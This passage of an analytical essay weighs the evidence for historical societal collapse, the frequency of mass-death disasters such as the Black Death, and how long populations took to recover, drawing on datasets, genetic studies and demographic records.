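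Other omissions make collapse look rarer than it was. Tainter thought that hundreds or thousands of collapses in societies without writing had gone unrecorded, and a collapse that ends record-keeping also destroys the evidence a coder would need. The 82 cases the team dropped for lack of data may well include more collapses than the 168 it kept. If a quarter of the dropped cases were collapses, the share among all 250 would be about 11%.

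The two biases could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either. The safest conclusion is that population collapse was much rarer than civil war among well-recorded crises, at about 5% against 50%. That gap is wide enough that it would remain even if many crises were coded wrongly, but the 5% figure is too unreliable to use as a base rate for all political breakdowns.

### Societies that escaped the worst

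Most of this research starts from structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone developed to explain state breakdown in early modern England, France, Turkey and China. According to the theory, three pressures build up together. Living standards fall for most people, more members of the elite compete for a limited number of high positions, and the state runs short of money and authority. As these pressures rise, a riot, a bad harvest or an assassination becomes more likely to set off a major crisis. The theory does not predict how much damage the crisis will do.

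Qing China fits this account fairly well. In the dynasty's first half, droughts and famines caused little unrest because state granaries fed the hungry. By the nineteenth century, farmland was short, corruption had ruined the granaries, and thousands of educated men could not get government posts. Similar natural disasters were then accompanied by a sharp rise in rebellion. But one well-chosen case is a weak test of the theory. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos reviewed 127 works in the field and found that researchers apply the theory far more readily than they test it.

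*Crises Averted* examines four societies that had the pressures and some of the violence but escaped the worst outcomes: Rome in the early Republic, England during the Chartist campaign for the vote, Russia under Tsar Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era of the early twentieth century.

The Roman crisis began in 494 BC, when ordinary citizens, the plebeians, withdrew to a hill outside the city in protest at debt, rents and military service. Over the next two centuries, the ruling families gradually cancelled debts, abolished debt bondage, distributed land and accepted tribunes to represent the plebeians. In 287 BC they gave the plebeian assemblies the power to make law. Hoyer and colleagues attribute these concessions to three conditions. Rome was at war in almost every decade, so the elite needed willing soldiers; enough of the elite saw reform as in their own interest;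 and conquest supplied farmland taken from other peoples.

For England and the United States, *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* gives most of the credit to lower inequality, a state with enough revenue and staff to carry out reforms, and rich people willing to accept some losses. In the United States, a coalition that included President Theodore Roosevelt and the industrialists J. P. Morgan and John Rockefeller backed safety rules, wage guarantees and collective bargaining. The authors contrast this with fourteenth-century Egypt, whose Mamluk rulers responded to floods and plague by spending heavily on monuments. Civil war and the murder of a sultan followed. The authors say the Mamluk empire collapsed soon afterwards, but Mamluk sultans ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517, well over a century later.

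Reform may plausibly have prevented disaster, but four cases chosen for their mild outcomes can't establish that, because other societies may have tried similar reforms and collapsed anyway. FJehn reports no correlation, across the full set of crises, between how severe a crisis was and how much reform followed. If reform usually limited the damage, milder crises should tend to show more reform, unless severe crises also forced societies to reform and so hid the effect.

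Timing is another problem, particularly for England. Parliament widened the vote in 1832 but rejected the Chartists' demands, and the movement faded after 1848. The next major extension of the vote came in 1867, too late to explain why there was no revolution in the 1840s. The researchers also give different dates for the crisis, with 1819 to 1838 in *Crises Averted*, 1838 to 1857 in *Navigating polycrisis* and 1830 to 1848 in Seshat's table.

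Some of the four societies only postponed the violence. Rome had more than a century without major popular unrest, but in 133 BC a group of senators murdered the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus, and a century of intermittent civil war followed. Alexander II freed Russia's serfs in 1861, but revolution brought down his dynasty in 1917.

### Breakdown from within or conquest from outside?

*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* presents a simulation by James Bennett in which a state can break down from within or lose all its land to neighbours. How often each happens depends on the rules that Bennett chose, not on a count of real states. A state takes over a border region if it can send 20% more warriors there than the current owner. It splits into two rival states when the warrior class in any region reaches 85% of the number that the land can support. Different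 thresholds would probably change how often states break down or are conquered.

Bennett compared the model with historical maps and population estimates for Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BC and AD 1500. The model reproduced much of the pattern in the number, size, location and lifespan of large states. These comparisons do not directly test how individual states ended, so they are weak evidence about how often real states broke down from within.

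A breakdown in Bennett's model is a split followed by civil war, which is not the same as a societal collapse. The fighting removes only warriors, for whom Bennett reserves 5% of what the land can support, and the farmers keep farming under one faction or the other.

Bennett's population figures suggest why losing a state altogether could be far worse than being conquered. Before AD 1000, land under large states seems to have supported about 12 people per square kilometre, compared with 4 on farmland outside them. Bennett attributes the difference to better defence against raiders and to shared infrastructure and farming methods. If that is right, a region that lost its state and got no replacement could eventually lose two-thirds of its people, while a conquered region would keep most of them. However, the comparison is between different places, and states may simply have formed where the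 land could already feed more people.

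## How often has a disaster killed a large share of all people alive?

The population collapses in the Crisis Database each struck a single city or region. The Copán valley lost nearly half its people, but those 13,000 were a tiny fraction of humanity. Disasters that killed at least 1% of everyone alive have happened about twice a century since 1500, if the usual death tolls are right. The Black Death of 1346–1353 is the one good example from the last two thousand years of a disaster that killed 10%, and there are a few doubtful ones.

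### A count of wars, famines and epidemics

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, 17 of which killed at least 1% in less than a decade. An earlier draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists those 17 as eight famines, five epidemics and four wars.

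Eleven of the 17 began after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. With so few events in 523 years, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 4% a year, even if every death toll is correct.

The death toll estimates are a bigger concern. Seven of the 11 events killed between 1.1% and 1.3% of humanity, so they would no longer qualify if the usual figures were a third too high. The Great Chinese Famine of 1959–1961 falls just short of the threshold, with 29 million deaths in a world of 2.97 billion. The ten-year limit also excludes slower disasters. The draft's estimates are 9.3% of humanity over two centuries for the Mongol conquests, and 4.7% over 65 years for the wars, famine and disease during the change from the Ming to the Qing dynasty.

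A disaster can kill 1% of humanity without reducing the world's population by 1%, because births offset deaths. In most premodern societies, around 3% of people died in an ordinary year, and births replaced them. World population rose from 2.27 billion in 1939 to 2.5 billion in 1950, despite the Second World War.

### The 10% figure is an extrapolation

Steinhardt's rate for disasters that kill 10% of humanity is 0.2% a year, or one every five centuries. He did not get this by counting, since the worst event since 1500, the Second World War, killed about 3.1%. He noticed that among events above 1%, frequency falls roughly in proportion to severity, and extended that line:

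yearly rate ≈ 2% × (1% / share of humanity killed)

A disaster ten times as deadly is therefore ten times as rare. Over 25 years, the formula gives a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity.

The formula fits the modern events poorly. It predicts five or six events above 2% since 1500, but the list has only two, the Second World War and the influenza pandemic of 1918–1920. The curve that best fits the 11 modern tolls is steeper and implies a 10% disaster only once in about 20,000 years. The Black Death makes that hard to believe, but the gap between 20,000 years and the formula's 500 shows that the modern events are weak evidence about much larger ones.

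The list has two events that killed more than 10% of all people alive, the Black Death and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian. Two events in roughly 2,000 years is a rate of 0.1% a year, half of Steinhardt's 0.2%. With so few events, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.36% a year, so Steinhardt's figure is possible but poorly supported.

### What happens to the missing early disasters?

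Steinhardt thinks many early disasters are missing from the record. The number of recorded disasters jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s. Recorded famines jump too, though better farming should have made famines rarer. Of the 80 recorded events since AD 1 that killed at least 0.1% of humanity, 51 came after 1500, or about ten a century, compared with two a century before.

He corrects for this by starting the count in 1500. This is sensible for the 1% rate, because a famine that killed five million people in the seventh century could easily have left no usable record. But it also excludes both events above 10%, so he had to extrapolate.

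Starting in 1500 does not remove the bias entirely. Steinhardt suspects that better records explain the cluster of disasters between 1850 and 1950. Two statistical tests found no significant change in the rate from decade to decade between 1500 and 1900, but with so few events they could easily have missed a real change. Smaller disasters may also be missing, since events that killed at least 0.1% occurred at a rate of 0.08 a year, less than half of what the formula predicts.

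Since 1945, no event on the list has killed 1% of humanity in under a decade. Steinhardt credits better food supplies and a long peace under American dominance, which he fears may be ending. Both explanations are plausible, but if such disasters happen twice a century on average, an 80-year gap would occur by chance nearly one time in five.

### The largest known losses

Steinhardt gives a single toll for each event, which hides most of the uncertainty. His figures for the three deadliest epidemics match the geometric mean of the ranges on Wikipedia, which is the square root of the product of the low and high estimates. For the Black Death, the range of 75 to 200 million deaths becomes 122 million, which is not a historian's count of the dead.

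Each share in the table is a low or high death toll divided by the world population given in Steinhardt's draft. The low toll for the Americas and both tolls for the Taiping war also come from the draft. The high toll for the Americas is Koch and colleagues' (2019) estimate of deaths by 1600. The other tolls are commonly quoted figures, and the high ones for An Lushan and the Three Kingdoms come from Chinese population registers.

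| Event | Deaths (millions) | Low share of humanity | High share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 75–200 | 17% | 44% |
| Plague of Justinian, 541–549 | 15–100 | 6% | 38% |
| Fall of the Han and the Three Kingdoms, 184–280 | Unknown–40 | Unknown | 17% |
| Mongol conquests, 1206–1405 | 30–57 | 7% | 13% |
| An Lushan revolt, 755–763 | 13–36 | 5% | 13% |
| European conquest of the Americas, from 1492 | 26–56 | 5% | 11% |
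| Influenza pandemic, 1918–1920 | 17–100 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| Taiping war, 1850–1864 (high figure adds famine to 1873) | 28–60 | 2.2% | 4.7% |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 60–85 | 2.6% | 3.7% |

The true death toll could be lower than even the low figures. If the Black Death killed half of Europe's roughly 80 million people, that was 40 million deaths, or 9% of humanity. Deaths in the Middle East and North Africa probably took the total past 10%, but reaching Steinhardt's 27% would take tens of millions more in Asia, where the evidence for plague in the 1340s is thin. Mortality also varied within Europe. Izdebski and colleagues (2022) used pollen from 261 sites to trace where farmland went out of use, and found that farming declined sharply in places such as Scandinavia and central Italy but held steady or grew in Poland, Ireland and much of Spain.

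### Did world population ever fall over a century?

World population probably fell in the fourteenth century. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, in their *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), estimated that it fell by 3%, from 360 million in 1300 to 350 million in 1400. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben (1979) estimated a fall of 13%, from 432 million to 374 million.

Biraben also estimates a drop from 256 million people in AD 200 to 206 million in 400, whereas McEvedy and Jones estimate 190 million at both dates. Neither reconstruction shows a fall in any century after 1400. Disease devastated the Americas in the sixteenth century, but growth elsewhere outweighed the losses.

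These totals are rough because researchers build them from regional guesses and fill in the years between. The series Steinhardt uses, from the website Our World in Data, puts the world's population at 450 million in 1346 and 472 million in 1451. If the Black Death killed 122 million people, the population would then have had to grow by 0.37% a year for a century to reach 472 million. Europe's population hardly grew in that period. Either the death toll is too high or the series smooths over most of the plague, so dividing the toll by the population gives a percentage that is far less exact than it looks.

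### When a tax register loses people

Two of the table's highest tolls come from subtracting the population in one Chinese register from that in an earlier one. Han officials recorded 56 million people in 157. Jin officials recorded 16 million in 280, after the Han dynasty had fallen and the Jin had reunited its three successor states. If the wars between those years had killed all 40 million missing people, about a sixth of humanity would have died.

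Many of the people missing from the count were probably still alive. During the wars, peasants put themselves under the protection of great landowners, who kept them off the tax rolls, and officials listed soldiers' families separately. The number of recorded households also rose faster than families can grow, from about 2.5 million in the register of 280 to nearly 3.8 million in a geographical survey of 282.

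The same thing had happened after Wang Mang's fall. The registers show 60 million people in AD 2, 21 million in 57 and 34 million in 75. Growth of 2.7% a year from 57 to 75 is almost impossible for a premodern farming population, so officials must have been registering people the earlier count had missed.

China's registered population fell from 53 million in 755 to 17 million in 764, after the general An Lushan revolted against the Tang dynasty. Steven Pinker counted the whole difference of 36 million as deaths in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). But after the revolt, military governors in the north-east ran their provinces almost independently and stopped sending population returns to the capital. According to an official tally in 807, 71 of the empire's 295 prefectures had reported no households.

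War, hunger and flight certainly killed very large numbers of people in both periods, but nobody can say precisely how much of the recorded population loss was deaths and how much was incomplete records. The An Lushan revolt counts as a 10% disaster if it killed 36 million people, which would be 13% of humanity, but not if it killed Steinhardt's 13 million, which would be under 5%.

### How deadly was the Plague of Justinian?

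Bubonic plague reached the Mediterranean in 541, during the reign of the Roman emperor Justinian, and kept returning until about 750. The historian Procopius, who was in Constantinople, wrote that the plague killed more than 10,000 people there in a day at its height. In *The Fate of Rome* (2017), the historian Kyle Harper argues that the first wave may have killed about half the empire's people.

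Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues (2019) rejected such figures in *The Justinianic Plague: An Inconsequential Pandemic?* They reasoned that the deaths of a quarter to a half of the population should have left evidence beyond a few dramatic texts. They found no clear break after 541 in inscriptions, coins, Egyptian papyri, burials or pollen from farmland, and concluded that the plague had little effect on the course of Mediterranean history.

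Peter Sarris (2022), writing in the journal *Past & Present*, defended the view that mortality from the plague was high. He pointed to Justinian's laws, including one from 544 in which the emperor complained that craftsmen and labourers were demanding two or three times their usual wages, as they could if labour had become scarce. Sarris also argued that ancient DNA shows the plague reached places where no writer mentions it.

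That DNA comes from the plague bacterium, *Yersinia pestis*, and was preserved in victims' teeth. Keller and colleagues (2019) found it in graves in Britain, France, Germany and Spain, including a rural cemetery at Edix Hill near Cambridge. In 2025 a team led from Florida reported nearly identical plague genomes from a mass grave at Jerash in Jordan. These were the first from the eastern Mediterranean, where the written accounts begin. Their similarity suggests a single rapid outbreak.

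The genetic evidence makes it hard to dismiss the plague as a minor event. It can show that the disease killed people across a huge area, but not what share of the population died. The wage law Sarris cites is good evidence of a serious labour shortage, at least around the capital. The other evidence shows no clear break, which still counts against the plague having killed half the population everywhere, although many pollen layers are too loosely dated to show a dip that lasted only a few decades.

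Even Harper's estimate is less than a tenth of humanity. The empire had perhaps 30 million people, so half would be 15 million, or 6% of the world. Steinhardt's 39 million is more than the empire's entire population and would require at least 24 million deaths in Persia, western Europe and other places with even thinner records. Without this plague, the Black Death is the only event on his list above 10%, and the counted rate falls to about 0.05% a year.

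### Did the Toba eruption nearly end humanity?

The eruption of the Toba volcano in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago was the largest of the past two million years. In 1998 the anthropologist Stanley Ambrose proposed that it had caused a volcanic winter and killed most of the people then alive. Such a bottleneck, or period of very low population, would explain why humans today vary so little genetically. Steinhardt repeats the claim, putting the drop in population at 97%. Notes in his draft give a fall from around 200,000 people to fewer than 10,000.

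Archaeologists have since found evidence that people lived through the eruption in several places. Petraglia and colleagues (2007) found similar stone tools above and below the ash at Jwalapuram in southern India. Smith and colleagues (2018) found microscopic glass from Toba at Pinnacle Point on the South African coast, where people stayed through the eruption and used the site more intensively afterwards. Sediment from Lake Malawi shows no marked cooling in East Africa at the time. A few sites are not enough to estimate how many people were alive, and newcomers could have made the later tools in India. But if 97% of humanity had died, most sites should show gaps in occupation, and these show none.

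Genetic studies find population declines in roughly the right period, but the declines look too uneven for a worldwide disaster. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* estimated past population sizes from 14 whole genomes. Between about 120,000 and 30,000 years ago, the ancestral population of the Khoisan of southern Africa fell only to 74% of its earlier peak and that of the Yoruba of West Africa to 31%, while those of Europeans and Asians fell to 8% or 9%. A small group leaving Africa and founding the populations elsewhere would produce this pattern.

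The timing also fits migration better. *Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest split from ancient Eurasian populations* puts the low point for non-African groups at about 60,000 years ago, some 14,000 years after the eruption. The method blurs sudden changes, so the date is weak evidence by itself. The small decline among the Khoisan is harder to reconcile with Ambrose's theory.

### The bottleneck of 930,000 years ago

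In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) estimated a more extreme decline, long before *Homo sapiens*. They calculated that the ancestors of people living today fell by 98.7% around 930,000 years ago, to about 1,280 breeding individuals. By their estimate, the population stayed that low for 117,000 years and then grew about twentyfold.

The method estimates past population sizes from the DNA of 3,154 living people. Some genetic variants appear in only one sampled genome, others in two, three or a hundred. The number of variants at each frequency, called the site frequency spectrum, depends on past population size because family lines, traced back in time, merge sooner in a small population than in a large one. The team's program, FitCoal, calculates the spectrum that a given population history would produce and searches for the history whose spectrum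 best matches the observed one.

The figure of 1,280 is an effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised, randomly mating population with the same genetic pattern. Estimates for individual populations ranged from 770 to 2,030. The actual number of people, including children and adults who left no descendants, would have been higher.

FitCoal detected the bottleneck in all ten African populations but, at first, in none of the 40 non-African ones. This is odd, because all living people share the same ancestors that far back. Hu and colleagues explained that the migration out of Africa left the other populations with too few ancient family lines to show the bottleneck. When they fixed the recent history in advance and searched again, they found a similar bottleneck in the 19 non-African populations they tested.

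Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, argued that the result was probably a statistical artefact. They used another program, mushi, to construct a history with only a mild decline but almost the same frequency spectrum. When they simulated genomes from that history, two other methods recovered the mild decline, but FitCoal wrongly reported a sharp bottleneck. Very different population histories can produce almost the same spectrum, so a close match is weak evidence for any one of them. Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans*, found that the bottleneck model fitted the genetic data worse than a model without the bottleneck.

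Members of the original team replied in 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues), which compared FitCoal and mushi with the average of ten billion simulations. FitCoal matched that average in 194 of 215 frequency categories and mushi was far less accurate, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026). When the team simulated a population with a severe bottleneck, only FitCoal detected the bottleneck.

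This is a good defence of FitCoal's arithmetic, and it weakens any criticism that relies on mushi alone. But a program that finds real bottlenecks may also find false ones, which was the main objection. Other methods did not find a comparably severe bottleneck in real genomes, and that still counts against FitCoal's result, although Hu and colleagues say those methods underestimate old bottlenecks.

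A milder decline is more plausible. *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* (2010) assumed a single, sudden tenfold drop in effective population size and estimated only its date, about 980,000 years ago, so it does not independently confirm that the drop happened.

A split in the ancestral population may have distorted all of these estimates. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025) found in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* that the genomes fit better if two ancestral populations separated about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago. The population that contributed about 80% of modern ancestry went through a severe bottleneck just after the split, long before the date that FitCoal gives. The other population had an effective size of about 39,000. If this model is right, a crash in one group of our ancestors left another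 intact.

The fossils are also evidence against a near-extinction of all humans. *Homo erectus* lived in East Asia between 950,000 and 650,000 years ago, although Hu and colleagues point to a scarcity of African and Eurasian remains from that period. The archaeologist Nick Ashton and the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer think humans were probably widespread inside and outside Africa at the time. In a commentary quoted in Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, they conclude that whatever caused the bottleneck had limited or short-lived effects on other human populations.

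Even a real bottleneck could have happened without a disaster like the Black Death. A population that shrinks by 0.43% a year, because slightly more people die than are born, loses 98.7% of its members in a thousand years. Genetic methods cannot distinguish that slow decline from a crash within a single decade that far in the past.

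## How long did populations take to regain their numbers?

Populations that lost half their people or more have taken from a few decades to more than four centuries to regain their earlier size. The size of the loss explains less of this variation than how long deaths kept the population from growing and how fast it grew afterward.

### The arithmetic of recovery

A population that grows at a steady yearly rate r multiplies by exp(rt) in t years. If a share s of the people survive a disaster, their numbers must multiply by 1/s to return to the old level. The recovery time in years is therefore

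T = ln(1/s) / r

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of people lost | Years at 0.1% growth | Years at 0.5% growth | Years at 1% growth | Years at 3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 693 | 139 | 69 | 23 |
| Three-quarters | 1,386 | 277 | 139 | 46 |
| Nine-tenths | 2,303 | 461 | 230 | 77 |

A population that loses nine-tenths of its people takes 3.3 times as long to recover as one that loses half, at the same growth rate. Growing at 0.1% a year instead of 3% makes recovery take 30 times as long. Farming populations before the nineteenth century rarely grew by as much as 1% a year for long, so they usually needed a century or more to recover from a heavy loss.

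The formula assumes that growth starts at once and nothing interrupts it. Suppose a halved population grows by 0.5% a year, but an epidemic kills 5% of the people every 20 years. Average growth falls to 0.24% a year, and recovery takes about 285 years instead of 139. If each epidemic kills 10%, the population never recovers, because 20 years of growth add slightly less than the next epidemic removes.

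### Downturns over 30,000 years

For most of the past, there are no population counts from which to calculate a growth rate. The broadest evidence is summed radiocarbon dates, a rough index of population. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed such dates from 16 regions, from the Arctic to the tropics, spanning 30,000 years. It defined a downturn as any period when the index was below the range expected from a region's steady growth trend.

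They found 154 downturns, with a median duration of 98 years. Nearly a third lasted 50 years or less, but 29 lasted more than 500. The index fell by more than half in 34% of the downturns. It was still below its starting level at the end of 86% of them, though in about 40% of all cases it had regained at least nine-tenths of that level.

The 98 years measure how long downturns lasted, which differs from how long populations took to regain their numbers. A downturn ends when the index returns to the band around the growth trend, whether or not the population has regained its earlier level. In 11 downturns in central China, Korea and the Caribbean, the index passed its starting level while it was still below the trend. Far more often, the downturn ended before the index regained its starting level, and in many cases another downturn began before it did. A full recovery therefore usually took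 longer than the downturn, but the durations do not show how much longer.

The 154 downturns can't give a base rate either, because Riris and colleagues used only studies that had reported at least one downturn. This excluded regions where the population may have grown steadily for thousands of years. They also dropped dips of ten years or less, which were the most likely to be statistical accidents. Radiocarbon dates are too imprecise to show most crashes from which populations recovered within a generation or two, so the sample leans towards slow recoveries.

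Riris and colleagues' main finding is that regions with frequent downturns withstood later ones better and recovered more fully. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups. The researchers speculate that people who lived through repeated crises learned from them and passed on what worked, such as investing in infrastructure or strengthening ties with neighbours.

The way the team measured frequency weakens this finding. They divided each downturn's place in its region's sequence (first, second, third and so on) by how long that downturn lasted. A short downturn therefore gets a high frequency even if the previous one happened 2,000 years earlier. Short downturns also have less time to become deep, so some link between "frequent" and "mild" would appear even if populations had learned nothing from earlier downturns. Measuring the time between downturns would be a better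 test.

Average recovery was about the same whatever the cause of the downturn. The original studies attributed 48 of the 154 downturns to the environment, most often drought, and gave no clear explanation for 65. With so many unexplained cases, a real difference in recovery would be hard to detect.

### England after the Black Death

England has one of the best population series for any premodern country that lost about half its people. In *English Medieval Population*, Broadberry, Campbell and van Leeuwen (2011) started from the 1377 poll tax, whose rolls left out children and people who evaded the tax. They assumed that children were 37.5% of the population and that collectors missed 10% of those who should have paid, which gave an estimated total of 2.5 million. They then used the number of tenants on individual manors to estimate the population before and after 1377, giving each county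 its proper weight.

| Year | Population of England (millions) | Share of the 1348 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1315 | 4.69 | 98% |
| 1325 | 4.12 | 86% |
| 1348 | 4.81 | 100% |
| 1351 | 2.60 | 54% |
| 1377 | 2.50 | 52% |
| 1450 | 1.90 | 40% |
| 1522 | 2.35 | 49% |
| 1541 | 2.83 | 59% |

The plague killed nearly half of England's people in three years, but the population did not reach its low point until a century later. England did not regain its pre-plague population of 4.81 million until around 1630, some 280 years after the plague arrived. From 1450 to 1630 the population grew by about 0.5% a year. If that growth had begun in 1351, England would have recovered by about 1470.

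The same country had recovered much faster from a single earlier disaster. The Great Famine of 1315–1317 and the hard years after it cut the population by 12%. The population then grew by almost 0.7% a year and regained its earlier level by the mid-1340s, about 30 years after the famine began. At that rate, it would have recovered from the losses of 1348–1351 in only about 90 years.

The date of recovery also depends on England's population before the plague, which is disputed. The historian Josiah Russell put the peak at about 3.7 million, which England regained in the 1580s. Michael Postan argued for about 6 million, which England did not regain until the 1750s. The recovery therefore took from about 235 to more than 400 years. Broadberry and colleagues make a good case for a figure between the two. A peak much lower than theirs is hard to fit with the tax returns, and by their calculation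 English farms could not have fed many more than 5 million people.

The low point of 1450 is less certain than the collapse. After that year there are too few manor records for a national estimate, and some historians think the population went on shrinking until about 1500. Broadberry and colleagues reply that it would then have had to grow implausibly fast to reach 2.83 million by 1541. They also point out that real wages began to fall around 1450, as they would if workers were becoming more plentiful, and that landowners were leaving more heirs.

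### Why did England take so long?

The usual explanation for the slow recovery is that the plague kept coming back. According to Brewminate's *The Economic Impact of the Black Death*, England had thirty plague years between 1351 and 1485, counting local outbreaks. The 1361–1362 outbreak killed perhaps 10–20% of the population, and the 1369 outbreak another 10–15%.

If those death rates are right, the two outbreaks together killed 19–32% of the population, yet England had only 4% fewer people in 1377 than in 1351. The population must have grown by roughly 0.7–1.3% a year between outbreaks, which is fast for medieval farmers. Broadberry and colleagues also think the population rebounded immediately, but that further epidemics wiped out the gains.

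Later plagues may have struck the young especially hard, which could have made them more damaging than their death tolls alone indicate. An epidemic that kills mainly the very young and the very old leaves couples who can replace the lost children. But if the next epidemic kills those children too, there are too few adults to have families twenty years later. Such a shortage would help to explain why the population was still falling in the fifteenth century.

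Brewminate suggests that Europe might have recovered from the Black Death in a generation or two if the plague had never returned. That is optimistic for two generations and barely credible for one, because about 40% of Europeans died. Regaining the earlier population would have required growth of 0.85% a year over 60 years, or 1.7% a year over 30.

Plague cannot be the whole explanation. It kept striking England until the 1660s, yet the University of Liverpool notes that the epidemics of the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries did not stop the population from recovering. Either those later outbreaks did less damage nationally, or something else held back growth in the fifteenth century. *Plague Mortality and Demographic Depression in Later Medieval England* (Poos, 1981) acknowledges that most historians blame repeated plague for the long decline, and re-examines the assumptions behind that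 view.

*Debasement and demography in England and France in the Later Middle Ages* (Mayhew and Ball, 2022) compares England with France, Flanders and Scotland and offers a rival explanation based on coinage. Where governments debased their coins by putting less silver in them, prices rose and populations and economies recovered sooner. England debased less and recovered slowly. Four countries are too few to separate the effect of coinage from those of war, trade and disease, but the comparison shows that countries hit by the same plague recovered at different speeds.

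The economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth offer another theory, which starts from survivors' higher wages. People with more money bought more goods made in towns, so more workers moved there. Towns were unhealthy, and trade and war spread disease, so death rates stayed high. In this account, people could stay richer than their ancestors for generations without the population growing.

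### How Europe's cities refilled

Much of Europe had regained its numbers by the mid-sixteenth century, according to Macmillan's *Long-Standing Obstacles to Population Growth*, so England's recovery was comparatively slow. In *Pandemics and Cities*, Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2022) studied the plague's effects in 165 cities, which held about 60% of western Europe's urban population in 1300. They compared the share of each city's people who died between 1347 and 1352 with its growth over the following centuries.

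Death rates differed widely and had little to do with a city's size or trade. Venice lost about 60% of its people and Milan about 15%. Cities that the plague reached early or in spring generally suffered most, and chance played a large part in when it arrived. The worst-hit cities had also not been growing differently before the plague, so comparing them with less affected cities is fairly convincing.

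A city's growth between 1300 and 1400 was 0.87 percentage points lower for each additional percentage point of its population lost to the plague. Harder-hit cities had therefore made up almost none of the difference after half a century. The gap narrowed to 0.28 points by 1500 and was gone by 1600. Jedwab and colleagues conclude that cities regained their earlier populations within two centuries on average. Ports, river towns and members of the Hanseatic League, a trading network of northern European towns, grew fastest.

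These figures show only that badly hit cities caught up with lightly hit ones, which would also have happened if every city had remained at half its old size. The claim of a full recovery is based on Europe's total population, which had returned to its earlier level by 1600.

A city can also refill with migrants while the countryside around it stays empty. When Jedwab and colleagues compared whole regions, each additional percentage point of plague mortality was associated with a 1.15-point loss in the population of existing cities by 1400, more than the plague deaths alone would explain. Badly hit regions also gained fewer new towns. The long-run estimate for regions is still negative, but too imprecise to distinguish full recovery from lasting damage.

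The death rates are rough estimates. Historians have a percentage for only 177 of the 274 places in the underlying collection. For 49 others, Jedwab and colleagues converted descriptions into numbers, so that "high" mortality became 50% and "decimated" became 80%. Their results held up when they compared only the most and least affected cities, where such errors matter least.

### How many people did the Americas lose?

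Europeans brought a series of new diseases to the Americas, along with war, forced labour and displacement. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) estimates that the population fell from 60.5 million in 1492 to about 6 million in 1600, a loss of 90%. Repeated epidemics can produce such a loss even if none is as deadly as the Black Death. If eight diseases arrive one after another and each kills 30% of the remaining people, fewer than 6% of the original population survive.

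Nobody counted the population of the Americas before the Europeans came. Koch and colleagues collected 119 published estimates for seven regions, added them up in every possible combination and took the median. Half of the combinations gave totals between 44.8 and 78.2 million. The researchers included every estimate without judging its quality, although figures for the island of Hispaniola alone range from 60,000 to 8 million.

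The true uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because adding up random combinations of regional estimates lets high ones cancel out low ones. In practice, a researcher's estimates tend to be high everywhere or low everywhere, depending on whether they trust the early Spanish reports. Henry Dobyns put the total at 112 million, while a widely quoted older figure is about 40 million.

The 87–92% range for the loss is also too narrow because Koch and colleagues varied their estimate of the population in 1492 but fixed the figure for 1600 at 6 million, the median of five published estimates. Published figures for the period after the epidemics run from 4.5 to 14.4 million. Combining these with the range for 1492 gives a loss of 68–94%.

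Genetic evidence supports a very large fall. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* reports that the effective population size of Native American groups fell by an average of 90% over the last 20 generations. The estimates range from 59% on the Pacific coast to more than 99% for some Mexican peoples. Effective size also falls when groups become isolated from each other, so the close match with Koch and colleagues' estimate of 90% may be partly coincidence.

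Some historians think the losses in Mexico were much smaller. McCaa (1995), in *Was the 16th century a demographic catastrophe for Mexico?*, describes a long dispute between "maximalists", led by Sherburne Cook and Woodrow Borah, and "minimalists", who followed Ángel Rosenblat. Cook and Borah used tribute records to estimate that central Mexico alone had 25 million people. Their critics disputed almost every step of this estimate, including how many people each payment represented. One critic described the smallpox epidemic of 1520 as a mild attack, whereas Koch and colleagues accept estimates that it killed 30–50% of Mexico's Indigenous people.

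Scholars disagree about how far the population fell. Whitmore (1991) wrote in *Sixteenth-Century Population Collapse in the Basin of Mexico* that hardly anyone seriously doubts it fell to a small fraction of its former size, but that almost everything else is open to argument.

How soon Indigenous populations in the Americas could begin to recover depends on why they declined. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* contrasts two explanations. In the more widely accepted one, people died mainly because they had never been exposed to the new diseases. In the other, disease was one of several causes, along with war, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates. If disease was the main cause, numbers should have begun to rise once most adults had survived the infections in childhood, whereas if conquest was the main cause, populations could not recover until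 colonizers treated them better.

In parts of the Americas, Indigenous populations kept falling for generations after European contact. The Indigenous population of the Inca heartland had fallen to about 670,000 by 1620, almost a century after the first smallpox epidemic there. In the Caribbean, only about 22,000 Indigenous people remained by 1570. Estimates of when the population of central Mexico reached its low point range from 1605 to about 1650, and in North America the low point may have come as late as the 1930s.

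### When did Mexico regain its earlier population?

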